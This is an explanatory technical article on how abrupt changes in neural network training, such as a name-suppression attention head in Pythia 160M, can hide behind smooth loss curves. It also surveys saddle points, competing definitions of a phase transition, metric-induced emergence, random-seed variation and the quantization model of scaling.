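# Abrupt changes during neural network training: how smooth loss curves hide them, and how symmetry breaking makes attention heads specialise

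## Training, loss curves and attention heads

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. People usually follow its progress with a loss curve, which plots the average prediction error over a dataset against training time. For language models, which predict missing or upcoming pieces of text, this curve is smooth for most of training. The parts of the network often improve less evenly, and some can change a great deal in a short time while the average error falls gradually. Much of the research on such changes concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

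Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed one such head, L8H9 (head 9 in layer 8), through the training of Pythia 160M, a small language model with about 160 million weights. Their test sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. After 2,000 training steps the model did worse than chance, giving "Mary" a higher probability than "John" on only 32 percent of the sentences. At that point L8H9 placed under 1 percent of its attention from the end of the sentence on the second "John". A thousand steps later it placed 85 percent there, and its output had begun to lower the model's score for "John".

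| Training step | Average loss on ordinary text | L8H9's attention on the second "John" | L8H9's direct push on the score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.734 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 3.140 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 2.964 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 2.801 | 0.692 | −4.590 |

The jump between steps 2,000 and 3,000 does not stand out in the loss column. The loss fell by 0.59 in the thousand steps before the jump, by 0.18 during it, and by about 0.08 per thousand steps afterwards, so the curve just appears to flatten out.

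This evidence has two weaknesses. Dahiya and Blondin report the loss at only five moments (the fifth is 2.677, at step 10,000), so they could have missed a small bump in between. They also chose L8H9 with hindsight, because replacing its output with its average did the most damage to the finished model on this task, and then traced it backwards through training. A head chosen this way has to become important at some point, but most of that change didn't have to happen in one interval, and the corresponding head in the larger Pythia 410M also went from 0.062 to 0.722 between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The change affects behaviour too. When Dahiya and Blondin copied only the final weights of L8H9 into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose from 32 to 69 percent. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen raised accuracy only to 36 percent, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the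 later one.

### Gradient descent and the average loss

Write $w$ for the list of all weights and $\ell(x_i;w)$ for the error on example $x_i$. The loss is a plain average over $n$ examples:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i;w).$$

For a language model, each example is a token (a word or piece of a word) to predict. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurs. A loss of 3.140 therefore corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4.3 percent, and a loss of 2.964 to about 5.2 percent.

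The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ collects the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Theorists often let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, so that the steps merge into a continuous motion called gradient flow. Engineers have the opposite worry, since computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would cost far too much. They use a batch instead, a fresh sample of examples whose gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one. For the models in *Pythia* (2023) a batch is 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one step uses 2,097,152 tokens and a thousand steps about 2.1 billion. (Most language models also train with a variant of gradient descent called AdamW, which rescales the step separately for each weight.)

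Because the loss is an average, a large improvement on a few tokens barely moves it. If a model acquires an ability that lowers the error by 2 on one token in a thousand and changes no others, the average falls by 0.002. That is about a ninetieth of the drop in Pythia 160M's loss between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Errors can also move in opposite directions and partly cancel. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked single tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* while induction heads formed (heads that make whatever followed the current token earlier in the text more likely). The model got much better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". The loss curve combined these changes with millions of other errors and showed only one small bump.

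To study a training run afterwards, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each Pythia run has 154 of them: one at the start, ten more up to step 512, and then one every thousand steps until step 143,000. With this spacing, a change in L8H9's attention that looks abrupt may have been a jump within fifty steps or a steady climb over a thousand.

They also need more than one run, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the random seed fixes both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, to give ten seeds per size. Training went much the same way across seeds, with accuracy starting to rise around step 1,000, although the loss spiked in two of the ten 410M runs. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine extra 160M runs from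 this collection and found the dip below chance in every one, with a mean accuracy of 28 percent at the lowest point. They checked only the model's behaviour in these runs, not the jump in the attention head.

### Curvature and saddle points

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives $\partial^2L/\partial w_i\partial w_j$, describes the curvature, which is how the slope changes nearby. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The loss bends upwards in directions with a positive eigenvalue, as in a bowl, and downwards in those with a negative eigenvalue, as on the top of a hill. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

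Two weights are enough to see this. Take a network that multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and train it to return the input unchanged, so that the right answer is $uv=1$. With suitably scaled inputs and squared error the loss is

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(1-uv)^2 .$$

At $u=v=0$ both slopes vanish, and the Hessian there is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $-1$, along the diagonal $u=v$, and $+1$, along the diagonal $u=-v$. Setting $u=v=a$ gives a loss of $\tfrac12(1-a^2)^2$, which falls to zero as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. Setting $u=a$ and $v=-a$ gives $\tfrac12(1+a^2)^2$, which rises as $a$ moves away from 0.

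If gradient flow starts close to the saddle, at $u=v=0.01$, both weights follow $da/dt=a(1-a^2)$. The loss begins at 0.500 and is still 0.495 at time 2 and 0.462 at time 3. Then it drops to 0.297 at time 4, 0.049 at time 5 and 0.002 at time 6. A stretch where the loss barely changes, like the one up to time 3, is called a plateau. During the plateau the weights grow exponentially from the start, roughly as $0.01\,e^t$, but the loss falls only by about $a^2$, which is tiny while $a$ is small. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle delays the drop by $\ln 100\approx4.6$ units of time and hardly changes its shape.

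These equations are a simplified version, for a single unit with one input and one output, of those Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) study in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. Their wider networks can pass several saddles in a row, and an attention head counts as a unit in their framework.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real language models. Near a saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is negative, this factor exceeds 1 and the displacement grows, so a smaller learning rate slows the escape without preventing it. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues looked for negative eigenvalues at over 3,000 checkpoints from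 more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. Negative curvature persisted through training, but after the opening phase it was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature (both adjusted for AdamW's rescaling). This does not establish that the models were near saddle points, because the gradient must also vanish at a saddle point.

### What an attention head computes

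Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position, and every layer adds something to these vectors. In a standard layer, several attention heads run in parallel, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Pythia 160M has twelve layers with twelve heads each, 144 in all.

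Let $h_t$ be the vector at position $t$. Each head has four matrices of weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, the head computes a query $q_t=W_Qh_t$ for the position that receives information, and a key $k_s=W_Kh_s$ and a value $v_s=W_Vh_s$ for each position that might supply it. For a model that reads from left to right, the head then adds to $h_t$ the vector

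$$\Delta h_t=W_O\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The fraction on the right is the softmax. It turns the match between a query and each key into positive weights $A_{ts}$ that add up to 1, and these are the attention figures in the table for L8H9. Queries and keys thus settle where the head reads from. The values and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what it writes.

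Here is a toy head with $d=1$, so queries, keys and values are single numbers. The text is "Mary John gave", and the query at "gave" is 2.

| Token | Key | Score (query × key) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| John | 1.5 | 3 | 0.84 | −2 |
| gave | 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum of the values is $-1.59$. If $W_O$ is the column $(1,\,0.5)$, the head adds $(-1.59,\,-0.79)$ to the vector at "gave". If a larger first number in this vector makes "John" more likely as the next token, then this head, which reads from "John", makes "John" less likely. This is roughly what L8H9 does in the finished model. With a query of 0.1 instead of 2, the weights would be 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33, so the head would roughly average the values over the text.

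The softmax alone can make steady growth in a token's score look like a jump in its attention weight. For example, if one token's score rises from 0 to 2, 4 and 6 while fourteen other tokens stay at 0, its attention weight rises from 0.07 to 0.35, 0.80 and 0.97. This effect may explain part of the jump from 0.009 to 0.849.

The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together. If a second head at "gave" writes $(0.40,\,1.00)$, the two together contribute $(-1.19,\,0.21)$. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so two heads in a layer could swap all their weights and the model's output would stay the same. The architecture therefore doesn't determine that head 9, rather than another head in layer 8, suppresses repeated names.

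### Next-token models and masked models

Like GPT, the Pythia models predict each token from the tokens before it, which is why the sums above stop at $s=t$. Every position produces a prediction and an error. The Pythia training sequences are 2,049 tokens long because the targets are the same text shifted by one place, so 2,048 predictions need one extra token.

BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is a masked language model, the other type. During training, a program picks a small share of the tokens, typically around 15 percent, and replaces most of them with a blank marker. The model has to recover the originals from the text on both sides. The sums in the attention formula therefore run over all positions, so a head can link a verb to a later object as easily as to an earlier subject. Only the chosen tokens count towards the loss. Because the two types of model are trained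 on different tasks, a loss of 3 in a masked model is not equivalent to a loss of 3 in a next-token model, and only the shapes of their loss curves can usefully be compared.

### Three questions about abrupt changes

Widely spaced checkpoints, the softmax, or a test that counts only exactly right answers can each make gradual growth look sudden. A sharp change can also be mistaken for a gradual one. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads each changed gradually but their combined effect was sharp.

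Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden improvements happen throughout training, but the loss curve looks smooth because it averages over them. Revealing them requires breaking down the average loss by example or by direction in weight space.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study of a simplified attention model, starts from the observation that specialised heads emerge in stages rather than all at once. The heads begin interchangeable and must somehow come to differ. The saddle in the two-weight example suggests how this could cause an abrupt change, with the weights moving away from the saddle slowly and with no visible effect on the loss until it drops quickly. It is still unsettled whether heads in realistic transformers follow that route.

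## What counts as a phase transition in training

Many researchers would call both the jump in L8H9's attention and the sudden drop in the two-weight network's loss phase transitions. The term comes from physics, where it has a strict meaning. People who study neural networks also use it in three other senses, and a change can fit one sense but none of the others.

### Jumps and kinks in infinitely large systems

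When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600 as the temperature passes 100 °C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. Density is the order parameter, a summary number that distinguishes the two phases. Because the density jumps, physicists call the transition first-order. When a magnet cools below a critical temperature, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero. This transition is second-order because the curve has a kink, but no jump, where the growth begins. Both curves are non-analytic at the transition, which means that no single power series describes either curve on both sides.

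Non-analyticity occurs only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the averages vary smoothly, but a glass of water contains so many molecules that the change looks abrupt.

Some idealised neural networks have phase transitions in this sense. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, analysed a network whose $K$ hidden units each apply an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of $N$ inputs. The output is the scaled sum of the $K$ results. A student network of this kind learns from $P$ examples labelled by a teacher network with the same design. Two order parameters tell most of the story. $R$ is the overlap between a student unit's weights and those of its own counterpart in the teacher, and $S$ is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. While $R=S$, the student's units are unspecialised. When $R>S$, each has come to match one particular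 teacher unit. The control parameter is

$$\alpha=\frac{\beta P}{NK},$$

the number of examples per student weight, multiplied by a factor $\beta$ that is small when training is noisy.

With two hidden units, $R$ and $S$ stay equal until $\alpha$ reaches about 23.7. Beyond that point the difference between them grows like $\sqrt{\alpha-23.7}$, and the error curve has a kink there, so the transition is second-order. With three or more units the transition is first-order. For $K=5$, a specialised solution appears at $\alpha\approx44.3$, but the unspecialised one is still more probable. At 46.6 the specialised solution becomes more probable, and the equilibrium error drops abruptly. The unspecialised solution remains locally stable until 62.8, much as very clean water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A practical training method could therefore get stuck in the unspecialised solution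 well past 46.6.

These results are exact only for infinitely many inputs and very noisy training, although simulations with 50 inputs and moderate noise agreed with them qualitatively. The calculation does not include training time. Each value of $\alpha$ represents a separate network that has reached equilibrium on its own dataset, so the control parameter is the amount of data.

Time is an awkward control parameter. If the loss is an analytic function of the weights, gradient flow gives a loss curve that is analytic in time, with no true jump or kink however steep it looks. A strict transition can appear only in a limit across many runs. The two-weight network has a limit of this sort. If both weights start at $a_0$, their square follows

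$$a(t)^2=\frac{1}{1+(a_0^{-2}-1)\,e^{-2t}}.$$

If we measure time in units of $\ln(1/a_0)$, the loss curve approaches a step as $a_0$ shrinks towards zero, dropping from 0.5 to 0 at time 1. But this sharpening comes from smaller starting weights, not a larger network, so a physicist would still not call it a phase transition.

For L8H9, the equivalent test would be whether the jump gets narrower as models get larger. The Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, too far to show this.

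### From one critical point to another

A second definition does involve time. A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, such as a minimum or a saddle point. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines a dynamical transition as a stretch of training that begins near one critical point and ends near another, with no other critical point in between. The two-weight network fits this definition exactly, because it goes from a saddle point to a minimum.

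Their main example, the toy model of superposition, is a small network for studying how a model can store more features than it has dimensions. It squeezes six numbers through two and tries to reconstruct them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only one of the six inputs is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. Each input has its own column in $W$, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. If two arrows are more than 90 degrees apart, activity in one input pushes the other's output below zero and the ReLU removes the error. If they are closer than that, some of the activity leaks through, and a negative bias $b$ has to hold it down.

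Four arrows can form a square without any leakage, but the network ignores two inputs. A pentagon or hexagon covers more inputs but needs longer arrows and more negative biases (−0.28 for the pentagon and −0.62 for the hexagon). Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points of the loss. They then trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, the batch method that real models use, and found that the loss plateaued at the values of the critical points they had catalogued. Some runs went from one kind of square to another and then to a pentagon.

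They made such paths easier to see by starting many runs very close to a critical point with a high loss. They could recognise the plateaus only because they had already worked out where the critical points were, which nobody has done for a language model. Pythia 160M's loss was still falling quickly just before L8H9's attention jumped, so the model as a whole was not near a critical point. L8H9's weights might still have been close to a saddle of the loss with the rest of the network held fixed, but Dahiya and Blondin did not measure the gradient with respect to those weights.

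### Shifts in Bayesian probability

The third definition comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different weights give the same output. Bayesian learning does not pick one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, the posterior, which depends on a prior $\varphi(w)$ and on how well the weights fit $n$ examples:

$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

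A Bayesian phase transition occurs when most of this probability moves from one region of weight space to another as $n$ grows. To compare regions, Chen and colleagues use the free energy, which is lower for regions with more probability. For a region $A$ it is approximately

$$F_A\approx nL_A+\lambda_A\ln n+c_A,$$

where $L_A$ is the lowest loss in the region, $c_A$ is roughly constant, and $\lambda_A$ is the local learning coefficient, which is smaller when more of the nearby weights are almost as good. With few examples, a region with a poor fit and a small $\lambda$ can win. With many examples, the loss term takes over.

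| Arrangement of arrows | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input ignored | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, constant guess of 1/12 for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The hexagon pins down three more numbers than the plain pentagon (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias), and each adds one half to the coefficient. The hexagon's lower loss favours it by $0.0206\,n$, while its higher coefficient counts against it by $1.5\ln n$. These terms balance at about 445 examples. The constants, which depend partly on the prior, move the predicted crossing to about 600. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

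Even this is not a strict phase transition, because the probability changes smoothly, though fairly quickly. If the crossing is at 600 examples and we count only these two shapes, the formula gives the hexagon a probability of about 14 percent at 500 examples and 86 percent at 700. Biehl and colleagues' calculation has the same mathematical form, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta P\varepsilon}$ for training error $\varepsilon$, so their $\beta P$ corresponds to $n$. They get a true jump because they let the network grow along with the data, whereas Chen and colleagues keep theirs at 18 weights and biases.

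The Bayesian and dynamical transitions in the toy model don't match up one to one. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent turn a pentagon into a hexagon, even with 1,000 training examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The two regions may be too far apart, or a barrier of high loss may separate them. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every dynamical transition does have a corresponding Bayesian one. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they observed and were inconclusive for two.

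Their definition of a region requires the point of lowest loss to lie inside the region, but any region around a saddle contains points with a lower loss than the saddle. Taken literally, the definition therefore leaves the two-weight network's transition with no Bayesian counterpart.

### Any rapid change in a metric

Most papers on language models use the term in a fourth sense, to mean any rapid change in a measured quantity. Kangaslahti and colleagues call this usage colloquial. Barez and colleagues adopt it deliberately, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure that need not be discontinuous. "Abrupt change" is a safer name because it doesn't imply critical points or infinite limits.

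| Example | Physics | Dynamical | Bayesian | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-committee machine | Yes, as $N\to\infty$ | Related plateaus appear in training | Yes for $K\ge3$ | Yes, as data grows |
| Two-weight network | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toy model of superposition | No, its size is fixed | Yes, between squares and pentagons | Yes, from pentagon to hexagon | Yes |
| L8H9 in Pythia 160M | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes |

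To say when such a change begins, Kangaslahti and colleagues use a formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how a masked language model acquires grammar. For a measured curve $f$ and a time window $D$, the break is at

$$\arg\max_t\;[f(t+D)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-D)].$$

The first bracket is the change just after $t$, and the second is the change just before it. Their difference measures acceleration, and the formula returns the time when this is greatest. For a rising curve such as accuracy, that is the start of a rapid rise. A falling loss needs its sign reversed first, or the formula will return the time when the drop levels off.

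Every finite curve has a point of greatest acceleration, whether or not anything abrupt happened. Take two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1 and are centred on step 50, one steep and one ten times more gradual:

$$f(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-50)/s}},\qquad s=1\text{ or }10.$$

With a window of 5 steps, the formula puts the break at step 47 for the steep curve and at step 37 for the gradual one. The acceleration there is 0.79 for the steep curve and 0.024 for the gradual one, but the formula returns only the time. It does even worse on a curve that rises like $\ln t$. That curve slows down throughout, and the formula returns the last checkpoint it can use because the curve slows down least there.

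The size of the acceleration is therefore worth reporting along with its time. For L8H9's attention, with a window of 1,000 steps, it is 0.85 at step 2,000, where the maximum for a steadily rising curve between 0 and 1 is 1. The same calculation for the improvement in Pythia 160M's average loss gives −0.42 at step 2,000, so the loss's improvement was slowing just as the head changed. Kangaslahti and colleagues' definition of a hidden breakthrough requires the average break in a group of examples to come after the overall loss has flattened, but like the formula, it sets no minimum size.

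### Can the metric create the jump?

A large acceleration might still come from the way researchers score a model. The best-known dispute about this concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump.

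Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For five tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
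| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but accuracy stays low for a while and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates this, because a model that is right 3 percent of the time will often score zero on twenty questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92 percent of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only if the model gives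 the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately, in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the images with an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This explains many of the reported jumps. The formula works just as well for checkpoints of one model as for models of different sizes, so the warning applies to training too. But the argument assumes that $p$ changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover cases where $p$ itself jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real emergence is impossible. All-or-nothing scores also measure something people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of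 metric is partly a question of what counts as mastering a task.

Smooth metrics can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues used one called the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this score can improve a great deal without the model learning anything about the task. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 percent averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model relates its answers to the questions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that abilities appear once the training loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping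 point remains under continuous metrics.

Other abrupt changes also remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the transitions in the masked model remained under continuous metrics. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported transitions, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in the underlying mechanisms.

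L8H9 shows why internal measurements alone aren't enough to identify a phase transition. The softmax may exaggerate the jump in the head's attention, so it helps to look at the head's direct effect on the score for "John" instead. That effect grew by 1.3 during the jump in attention and then by an average of 1.6 per thousand steps. By this measure, the head's effect started quite suddenly but then kept growing at about the same rate, which looks more like a kink than a jump.

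### Steps, logarithms and learning rates

The choice of horizontal axis can also make a change look abrupt. Suppose accuracy follows $t/(t+1000)$ after $t$ steps. On an ordinary axis, it rises fastest at the start and then slows down. On a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width, it forms an S, passing through 9 percent at step 100, 50 percent at step 1,000 and 91 percent at step 10,000. With a small window, the break formula finds a break near step 270 on the logarithmic axis, but on the ordinary axis it just returns the last usable checkpoint.

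Van der Wal and colleagues describe the training of the Pythia models in powers of ten, with an initial learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a "critical" phase from 10,000 to 100,000. The two phases have the same width on a logarithmic axis, but the initial one takes up 6 percent of the 143,000 steps and the critical one 63 percent. These phases are a good description of when most learning happens, but they don't show that anything changed abruptly at the boundaries.

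No axis is neutral, so it makes sense to check a transition on several. The transitions in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* do not depend on a thresholded scale on either axis. L8H9's jump in attention also passes this check, because steps 2,000 and 3,000 are close together on both kinds of axis. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plots abilities against training loss instead of size or time, so that it can compare different models at the same loss. The drawback is that the loss hardly moves late in training, so tens of thousands of steps can shrink to a thin strip of the graph, and anything that improves during them will look steep.

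The learning rate can also affect how abrupt a change looks. In Pythia's training, it rises over the first steps and then slowly declines. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from the models' internal vectors at successive checkpoints, and measured how far the classifiers' directions turned between checkpoints. The turning roughly followed the learning-rate schedule, with a peak around step 2,000, where the warm-up ends. L8H9's attention jumped in the next thousand steps, when the learning rate was still close to its maximum, so the schedule may explain part of the jump's apparent speed. Plotting the change against the sum of all learning rates so far, the closest equivalent to time in gradient flow, would help separate the schedule's effect from the change itself.

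### Repeating the run with other random seeds

Training only one model per size can also make a gradual trend look like a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the proportion of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trains one model per size will probably see that jump, even though the chance of success rises gradually.

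One change was abrupt even across the whole population of seeds. No seed succeeded below a certain size, but a cluster of successful seeds appeared once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most seeds succeeded only at sizes well above this, so the size at which a typical run jumps is a poor guide to the smallest model that can learn the task.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest error on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the data was multiple-choice questions, one cluster of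 models never learned to answer in the required format, and the distribution of continuous loss on the questions across runs also had more than one peak ($p<0.001$). The distribution of general training loss had a single smooth peak. The 80 runs shared most of their initial weights, so they are weaker evidence than 80 models trained from scratch.

Near a first-order transition, a finite system can be in either phase, so a physicist would expect the results from many training seeds to form two clusters. Near a second-order transition, a single cluster would usually spread out and split. Histograms of these results could therefore help distinguish the two types of transition in networks far too small to show a true jump or kink. They cannot prove that a transition is first-order, because training can also end in two different places for reasons unrelated to a large-size limit.

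Zhao and colleagues varied model size and data, but changes during training can also be compared across seeds to see whether they happen at the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for stages in the Pythia runs by fitting a statistical model that uses measures such as the size and spread of the weights to assign each checkpoint to one of five hidden states. In the 160M model, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in all ten seeds. Later changes came around steps 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and their timing differed by only one or two thousand steps between seeds.

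The consistent timing across seeds rules out a lucky run, but it doesn't show that the changes were abrupt. Van der Wal and colleagues chose the number of states in advance to make model sizes comparable, and a five-state model will divide even a slow drift into stages. In the 14M model, the last three changes come at about steps 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, almost evenly spaced, as expected from a slow drift. The learning-rate schedule may also explain the consistent timing, because all the seeds used the same schedule and any change it caused would come at the same step in every run. Only runs with a different schedule could show whether it caused the changes.

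## How a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes

A loss curve can stay smooth through an abrupt change because the loss averages that change with many others, because some predictions get worse while others improve, or because the network's internal workings change without altering its predictions much. Conversely, the loss can stay flat and then drop suddenly even though the network has been making steady progress internally.

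### Many sharp drops and a smooth average

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills to learn, and each one matters for an equal share of the tokens. On the tokens that depend on skill $k$, the loss falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve centred on step $t_k$:

$$\ell_k(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(t-t_k)/100}}.$$

The loss on each skill takes about 590 steps to fall from 0.95 to 0.05. If the centres of these drops are 100 steps apart, learning all the skills takes about 100,000 steps. Each skill lowers the average loss by 0.001, or 0.1 percent of its starting value, which is one pixel on a graph 1,000 pixels high. Around six drops overlap at any moment, and away from the two ends they add up to an almost perfectly straight line. This line falls by 0.01 per thousand steps, and its slope varies by less than one part in a million. At its steepest, the loss on a single skill falls 250 times as fast as the average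 loss.

The even spacing of the drops makes the curve in this example smoother. If the drops come at random times, a window of 1,000 steps contains about ten of them, give or take three, so the slope varies by about a third from one window to the next. The curve still typically stays within about 0.03 of a straight line. But if the drops for 100 skills come together, the average visibly falls by 0.1 in a few hundred steps. Averaging hides only changes that are small or spread out. This may be why induction heads, which help with many tokens at once, leave a visible bump.

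Real loss curves aren't straight lines. They slow down, often roughly as a power law, in which the loss above some floor is proportional to training time (or model size) raised to a negative power. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how abrupt changes could produce this shape too. They assume that a model has either learned a skill or not, and that it learns the most useful skills first. The $k$-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens

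$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$ and makes the shares add up to 1. Each token depends on exactly one skill, and its loss is $b$ before the model learns that skill and $a$ afterwards. Once the model has learned the first $n$ skills, its average loss is

$$L_n=a\sum_{k\le n}p_k+b\sum_{k>n}p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k .$$

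For large $n$, an integral is a good approximation to the last sum. Since $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$,

$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss by a factor of 2.5. Learning the first skill removes 32 percent of the removable loss, which would be an obvious drop, but learning the hundredth removes only 0.05 percent. The curve therefore looks smooth only after the model has learned the most common skills.

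To turn this into a curve over training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill twice as rare takes twice as many steps to learn. The number of skills the model has learned after $S$ steps is then roughly proportional to $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss above the floor is proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The active control bit selects three of the task bits, and the network has to determine whether an odd number of those three are on. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha=0.4$. In small networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

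Learning times grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of the $p_k^{-1}$ that the theory predicts, and the average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. Using the measured learning times raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may come from the finite number of subtasks, because a true power law would have infinitely many.

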